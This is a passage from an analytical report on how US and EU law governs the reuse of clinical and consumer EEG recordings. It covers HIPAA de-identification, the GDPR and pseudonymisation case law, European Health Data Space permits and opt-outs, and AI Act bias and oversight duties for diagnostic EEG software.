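| A university uses it in a study | Needed, unless a board waives it |

HIPAA's restrictions depend mainly on whether a recording is identifiable. Once a recording is de-identified, HIPAA does not restrict what it is used for. A vendor may therefore need permission to train a seizure detector on named recordings but not to train an attention tracker on de-identified ones. State medical privacy laws or the hospital's own contracts can be stricter.

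The patient may never learn of the reuse, because the hospital's privacy notice must describe the kinds of uses it makes of patient information but need not name the vendor. Patients can ask a hospital to restrict how it uses their information, but the hospital can usually refuse. HIPAA gives them a right to copies of their records, which Girardi lacked under Emotiv's free licence. It gives them no general right to have records deleted. Consumers have that right in three of the states with brain-data laws, according to Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices*.

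Cooley notes that Vermont's law also lets a headset company use recordings for other purposes after de-identifying them to the state's standard, so the contrast between patients and consumers is slightly less sharp. Both systems depend heavily on whether removing names from an EEG makes it anonymous.

Demand for such recordings is also growing. Hanley and colleagues describe early "Brain-Data-as-a-Service" companies, which standardise brain data and license them to other developers. HIPAA would not stop a hospital from selling de-identified EEGs to such a company.

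### Is a raw EEG a biometric identifier?

Safe Harbor's list includes "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints". The rule doesn't define the term further or mention EEGs. If an EEG waveform is itself a biometric identifier, no archive could release raw EEGs under Safe Harbor, even after removing the other identifiers.

The word "including" shows that fingerprints and voiceprints are only examples, which supports counting EEG as a biometric identifier. Researchers can match EEGs recorded from the same person months apart. Like an EEG, a fingerprint can be linked to a name only by comparing it with a named reference. If both can single out a person, it is hard to see why only the fingerprint should count.

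The opposing argument is that an identifier is something people actually use to establish identity. Hospitals record EEGs to diagnose patients, and no public register of named EEGs exists like a police fingerprint database. EEGs also identify people much less reliably than fingerprints do, as Kumar and colleagues' results for Temple patients show. A broad reading of "identifier" could also cover heart recordings and brain scans, which would end the use of Safe Harbor for much of medicine. Temple's team kept the waveforms, so they evidently took the narrower view.

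A compromise would be to count a template made from an EEG as a biometric identifier, but not the raw recording. The template would be a file of features that a company extracts to recognise people, much as a voiceprint is a set of measurements extracted from speech to recognise the speaker. The weakness is that anyone with the raw EEG can make the template.

Safe Harbor also has a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". In 2012 guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services explained that such a characteristic distinguishes a person and allows identification. Judging from their ratings, Pernet and colleagues' experts would probably say that an EEG distinguishes a person but seldom allows identification.

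Under the same guidance, knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself give a hospital "actual knowledge" that its data are identifiable, so a hospital that knows the research on EEG identification can still use Safe Harbor. It would be in a weaker position if it knew that a particular buyer held named EEGs of the same patients.

State lawmakers have not agreed on how to classify neural data either. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes a Virginia bill that would classify neural data as biometric, while Connecticut treats them as a separate kind of sensitive data. These state classifications do not determine what the federal rule means.

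The narrower reading is probably the better interpretation of current HIPAA, because it fits the ordinary meaning of "identifier" and long-standing practice. But relying on that reading was much safer when few people owned an EEG headset. For a public release, a hospital would do better to get an expert determination, which requires someone to assess the waveform rather than assume it is harmless. Clinical EEGs often come with video, and the hospital would have to remove the patient's face and voice under any of these readings.

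### Do brain data need special rules?

Supporters of special protection want to give people firm control over their brain data before it becomes a commodity. Daniel Zolnikov, the Republican senator who sponsored Montana's law, told Truthout that he wanted a strict rule that "you own this completely". Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University and one of Hanley's co-authors, fears that monitored workers may avoid even thinking about joining a union. People have much less control over what an EEG records than over what they type, and the recording may reveal an illness they don't know they have.

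In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) agrees that the law should protect neural data but argues that this is far from enough. He objects that many definitions of neural data leave out the peripheral nervous system. His larger point is that companies can learn much about people's thoughts and feelings from data unrelated to brain recordings, so protecting the mind would require radically changing how the law regulates personal data in general.

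His objection to the definitions matters little for EEGs, which every definition includes, but more for the heart channel in the same file. His larger point is stronger, because Farahany herself told LAist that brain data currently reveal less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate. A strict rule for EEGs could push employers towards those sources without giving workers much more privacy. Delaware's law partly addresses this problem. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, it treats an inference as sensitive if a company uses it to reveal a sensitive trait, whatever data the inference came from.

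In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), José M. Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center proposes regulating the uses of neurodata. Muñoz contributed to a brief supporting Girardi in the Emotiv case. He is concerned that differing state definitions could obstruct basic research, and he argues that rules based on use would protect both researchers and the people whose data they study.

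This approach suits hospital EEGs better than state laws do. Whether those laws apply depends on who collected a recording and whether it still identifies someone, so a patient's recording can fall outside both them and HIPAA. A ban on using EEG models to screen job applicants or set insurance premiums could apply whether the training data came from a headband or a hospital, while still letting hospitals test a seizure detector for bias.

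However, rules based on use may not cover pretraining a foundation model, which is not yet a use in the ordinary sense. Regulators may also not discover a harmful application until thousands of people have copies of the model. Some limits therefore need to apply when the recordings or the model are transferred. Patients may object to a company profiting from their recordings even if the product is harmless, and a ban on harmful uses does not address that objection.

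Hospitals can already limit by contract how vendors use brain recordings. A contract could let a vendor de-identify recordings only to develop named medical products, forbid it to pass the recordings on, and require it to put the same restrictions in the licence of any model it trains.

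## Europe: permits to reuse health data and delayed duties for medical AI

US privacy law mostly stops applying to a recording once a hospital has de-identified it. In the European Union (EU), a recording labelled with a code instead of the patient's name can still be personal data, and each use of it then needs a legal basis. But from March 2029, EU hospitals will have to supply EEGs to public bodies on request, unless the patient has objected. Those bodies will let approved applicants, including companies, analyse the recordings on a secure computer system. The EU's AI Act requires makers of diagnostic software to check their data for bias, but the EU has delayed that duty for medical devices until August 2028.

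### A clinical EEG under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts information about health in a special category, along with ethnic origin and genetic data. A clinical EEG belongs there even if it is normal. To use such data, an organisation needs a general legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, which otherwise bans the use of special categories. These are the usual combinations:

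| Use of the EEG | Legal basis (Article 6) | Exception (Article 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and reading it for the patient's care | Public task, legal duty or contract | Health care |
| Research with consent | Consent | Explicit consent |
| Research without consent | Public task or legitimate interests | Scientific research, under a law with safeguards |
| Checking that a device is safe | Public task or legal duty | Quality and safety of care, under a law with safeguards |

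A patient who agrees to have an EEG gives medical consent, which is separate from consent under the GDPR. The hospital normally doesn't rely on GDPR consent to store and read the recording, so the patient can't force the hospital to delete the file by withdrawing consent.

The GDPR also lets each country add conditions for health data. Some countries require consent for research where others accept a waiver, so a study across several countries may have to follow different rules for the same kind of recording.

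### When a coded recording is personal data

Pseudonymisation means replacing a patient's name with a code and keeping the key separately, as Temple's team did. Data are anonymous, and outside the GDPR, only if nobody can identify the patient by means they are reasonably likely to use. It was long unclear whether this test covered anyone who might identify the patient or only the organisation holding the data.

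The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, settled much of this. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments, labelled with codes instead of names, to the auditing firm Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told those people.

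The court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because the coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and it depends on what that organisation knows. The SRB therefore had to inform the commenters even if Deloitte could not identify them.

The case fell under the data protection law for EU institutions. That law and the GDPR define personal data the same way, so the ruling also guides how courts interpret the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

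Under the ruling, the same EEG file can be personal data for one holder but not for another. It is personal data for the hospital that keeps the key. It probably isn't for a university laboratory with no other recordings of the patient, since Pernet and colleagues' experts thought re-identification unlikely. It may well be for a headset company that holds named recordings of some of the same people. The file could also become personal data for the laboratory if it later acquired named recordings.

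The hospital's duty to inform patients doesn't vary in this way. If it plans to send coded EEGs to a company, it should tell patients at the time of recording and name at least the kind of recipient.

The law has not changed since the ruling. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The EU's national governments announced their position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

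### Which EEGs hospitals must share, and for what

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) sets up the European Health Data Space. For secondary use of health data, it requires each country to designate at least one health data access body, a public office that decides who may use the data and for what. Public and private hospitals must supply the data this body requests. Companies that develop health products must do the same unless they are very small, so an EEG manufacturer could have to share recordings it holds. Trade secrets don't exempt a company from sharing, but the access body must protect them and refuse access if it can't.

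The regulation covers electronic health records and data from medical devices. A hospital EEG is at least one of these, though the regulation doesn't name EEGs. It also covers wellness apps, so it may cover some consumer headsets. Countries can set stricter safeguards for wellness, genetic and biobank data, but not for ordinary hospital EEGs.

Any person or organisation may apply, but only for listed purposes. These include health research, teaching, and the training and testing of algorithms for medical devices. The research must aim to benefit patients, health professionals or others who use its results. Applied to EEGs, the rules would probably give these answers:

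| Proposed use | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| A university studies early signs of dementia | Allowed |
| A company trains a seizure detector | Allowed |
| A manufacturer compares its software's accuracy in children and adults | Allowed |
| A company develops a headband to measure concentration at work | Refused, unless it can show a benefit to health care |
| An insurer sets premiums | Banned |
| An employer decides whom to hire | Banned |
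| A company targets advertising | Banned |

This is close to the rules based on use that José M. Muñoz recommends for brain data.

### One hospital's recordings

Suppose a hospital in Portugal has EEGs from 10,000 patients, and a company wants to know whether its EEG reader misses more abnormal recordings in children than in adults. The company applies to the Portuguese access body. It must describe the recordings it needs, the expected benefit and its safeguards, and name everyone who will have access. The procedure then has these time limits:

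| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The access body grants or refuses a permit | 3 months, or 6 if extended |
| The hospital supplies the recordings | 3 months, or 6 if extended |
| The access body makes them available to the company | 2 months, unless it sets a longer period |
| The company uses them | Up to 10 years, with one extension of up to 10 more |
| The company publishes its results | 18 months after it finishes |
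| Deletion of the recordings from the secure environment | 6 months after the permit expires |

The company might therefore have to wait eight months for the recordings, or 14 if both extensions apply. Temple's archive is much faster, but its staff don't have to judge whether each project benefits patients.

The access body must supply anonymised data if they are good enough for the purpose, but here they probably aren't. Software that hides identity can reduce a diagnostic model's accuracy, as it did with SAFE's alcoholism detector, so the company would need the original waveforms. The access body would give each patient a code and keep the key itself or leave it with a trusted third party. It could also replace exact ages with narrow bands, which would still allow the comparison.

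The company never receives a copy of the recordings. Its named staff log in to a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that records what they do. They bring in their software, run it on the EEGs and ask to download a table of results by age. The access body checks that the table contains no personal data before releasing it.

If the staff tried to identify a patient or take personal recordings out, the company could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The access body could also exclude the company from the system for up to five years.

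The arrangement suits this kind of test well, because only a table needs to leave the environment. Training a model is harder. The regulation allows companies to train algorithms, but they may download only non-personal data, and the articles on downloads don't mention trained models. The access body would have to decide whether a model's weights could reveal anything about individual patients, which researchers don't yet know for EEG foundation models. Training a large model would also take far more computing power than a simple test, and the environment may not have enough.

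The bans on harmful uses apply to data obtained through a permit. It is less clear whether they still apply after a model has left the environment, or to someone who downloads it later. The workplace surveillance that Hanley and colleagues fear could therefore happen. Access bodies can attach conditions to a permit, and one should restrict any model trained on patients' EEGs to medical use.

The rules on secondary use apply to ordinary hospital recordings from 26 March 2029, and to data from clinical trials, device studies and research cohorts from 26 March 2031. Until those dates, the GDPR and each country's own rules determine who may reuse an EEG.

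### Opting out instead of consenting

Patients will be able to opt out of data reuse at any time, without giving a reason, and to opt back in later. Countries will no longer be able to require consent for reuse under this system.

The right to opt out has limits. It doesn't affect permits that the access body has already granted, so if a patient opts out the day after a company gets a ten-year permit, the company could use their EEG for all ten years. A hospital also doesn't have to keep a key linking recordings to patients just to find the recordings of people who object. And a country may let public bodies use opted-out patients' data for important research, such as work on rare diseases, if they can't get the data another way in time. A patient with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease might therefore have no effective right to refuse.

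The best argument for opt-out is that it leaves fewer patients out. The resulting error in any average is:

error = share of patients missing × (average among those included − average among those missing)

The first phase of the Canadian stroke registry required consent, and 61% of eligible patients were missing from it. If the same share of patients with abnormal EEGs were missing from a test of a model, and the model's sensitivity was 15 points higher in those who took part than in those who didn't, the measured sensitivity would be about 9 points too high. If only 5% had opted out, it would be less than one point too high.

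The 5% is an assumption and may not hold for every group. If 30% of one ethnic group opted out because its members trusted hospitals less, the data would underrepresent them again, although probably less than a consent system would.

The main objection to the opt-out is that silence doesn't show agreement. The GDPR does not count silence as consent, and the European Health Data Space relies on other legal bases. Some patients will never hear that they can opt out, especially if they don't read the country's language or were unconscious when staff recorded the EEG. Access bodies must publish who has received data and why, but this helps only people who look for the information.

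The regulation doesn't require countries to offer patients separate choices for different uses of their data. A patient willing to let a university, but not a company, use their recording may have to refuse both, which would also keep the recording out of tests for bias.

Opt-out seems the better system for research inside a secure environment, where patients keep substantial protection even if they never make a choice. The case for it is weaker when a company takes a trained model out of that environment and sells it. Either way, the hospital should explain the right to opt out in the letter for the EEG appointment, which costs almost nothing and reaches the patients whose recordings could be reused.

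### What the AI Act asks of an EEG reader

The AI Act imposes its main duties on high-risk systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if medical device law requires an independent assessment. Device law requires this for almost all software that informs a diagnosis, so a program like autoSCORE would count as high-risk. AI developed and used solely for research is exempt, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exemption would cover DeepEpilepsy as a research project, but not if a hospital started using it to diagnose patients.

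| Duty | Who must comply | What it means for an EEG reader |
|---|---|---|
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Manufacturer | Training and test recordings should suit the intended patients and the setting, including the equipment |
| Examine the data for bias and take steps against it | Manufacturer | Look for likely causes of missed diagnoses in some groups, such as too few recordings from people with coiled hair |
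| Explain performance in the instructions | Manufacturer | Where appropriate, give accuracy for specific groups |
| Allow human oversight | Manufacturer | Let a neurologist understand the output, override it and guard against trusting it too much |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Hospital | Have someone who can actually read an EEG |
| Supply suitable input data, where the hospital controls them | Hospital | Use electrodes, filters and sampling rates that suit the software |

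Unlike the FDA's draft guidance, these duties are binding. But the act sets no maximum gap in accuracy between groups and doesn't say how many patients are enough. Representative data don't guarantee equal accuracy. autoSCORE missed more abnormal recordings in children even though its training data included many young people. Holberg could perhaps satisfy the rule on data without closing that gap.

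Human oversight would catch an abnormal EEG that the software labels "Normal" only if the neurologist still read the whole recording, which would remove much of the time the software saves.

### August 2028 for medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards were late. The December 2027 date is for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices have until August 2028, a year later than before. These are the dates that matter for EEG software and recordings:

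| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment, including wider permission to use sensitive data in bias tests |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for separately listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices, including diagnostic EEG software |
| 26 March 2029 | Permits and opt-outs for hospital EEGs |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

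Many products may remain exempt when the new duties start to apply in August 2028. If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a system in the EU before that date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030, though it is debatable whether public hospitals count as public authorities.

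This could discourage manufacturers from improving their models, because retraining a locked model to work better in children might trigger the duties, while leaving it unchanged would avoid them. Planned updates like Ceribell's may or may not count as significant changes. A hospital buying software in 2028 should ask when the manufacturer first sold it in the EU, and could require the same bias checks by contract.

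Manufacturers must also comply with medical device law, which requires evidence that a product is safe and performs as intended. A notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale, assesses compliance with both laws together. Team-NB, an association of these bodies, notes that the July amendment did not change this, but warns that notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act. Bodies already approved for devices may, under certain conditions, assess AI for 18 months from July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin.

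The trade group MedTech Europe objects to parallel requirements. The European Parliament had supported moving the AI requirements into device law, but the national governments wanted to keep both and prevailed. As a compromise, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the matching AI Act duties. Limiting them seems reasonable for paperwork and risk management, but bias checks are a poor candidate because device law has nothing as specific.

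The arrangement could change again before it takes effect. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026).

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Testing accuracy by ethnic group requires data on patients' ethnic origin, which the GDPR puts in a special category. The AI Act already let makers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The July amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to hospitals and to makers of other AI systems. The permission applies now, two years before the duty to check for bias applies to medical devices. Article 4a does not require hospitals to test for bias.

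The permission has six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, including by pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- Nobody else receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
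- It records why it strictly needed the data.

EU data protection authorities had asked for limits of this kind in January 2026. The National Law Review reports that they wanted sensitive data to still be used only when strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards.

The ban on sharing is probably the hardest condition to meet for EEG. A precise estimate of sensitivity for a small ethnic minority requires about 246 abnormal recordings from that group, and a single hospital may not have that many. Under Article 4a, several hospitals could not simply pool their patient records, but they could combine their counts of detected and missed abnormal recordings.

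Deletion also makes it harder to recheck software after an update, because a hospital that has deleted its patients' ethnic data after one test would have to collect them again to test the next version. The hospital could reasonably set a retention period that covers planned updates, but it would have to delete the data earlier if it corrected the bias before that period ended.

Many European hospitals don't routinely record ethnic origin, and Article 4a doesn't provide missing data, so they would have to ask patients. A careful hospital would apply the same conditions to records of hair texture, which can suggest ethnic origin.

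The EEG and the diagnosis are special categories of data, unlike age and sex. Hospitals already hold all of these for care and can usually use them to check the quality of their own software. They therefore have little legal reason to delay comparing its accuracy between children and adults, or between men and women.

### UNESCO, the OECD and the European Group on Ethics

Three recent texts on brain data are not legally binding. One is UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, in which UNESCO asks governments to protect neural data as sensitive. This adds little for hospital EEGs in the EU, which are already protected as sensitive because they are health data. It matters more in countries without strong health privacy laws, and for headset recordings that a company might claim are not health data.

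In October 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on neurodata governance that included a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the paper recommends common standards, secure ways of sharing neurodata and clearer rules on who is responsible for the data. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neuro Rights Foundation, highlighted the finding that the companies dealt with medical device regulators but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. The sample is small, and a company can follow privacy law without contacting the authority. Still, a hospital shouldn't take a device certificate as evidence that anyone has checked how the manufacturer handles recordings.

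In September 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published the Ethics Advice Mechanism statement *Governing neuro-AI*. The group argues that rules about individual data are too narrow because devices, cloud services, models and business practices now form a single infrastructure. Much of the statement concerns systems that could influence people's thinking through continuous feedback, which diagnostic EEG software doesn't do. The group also acknowledges that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed.

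The point about infrastructure does apply to clinical EEG. Ceribell supplies the headband, stores the recordings, trains the software on them and sends out the updates. In Europe, the GDPR would govern such a company's recordings, while device law and the AI Act would govern its software. A hospital would have to assemble the evidence itself to see whether a change in one part, such as a new electrode layout or a new use of stored recordings, had affected the others.
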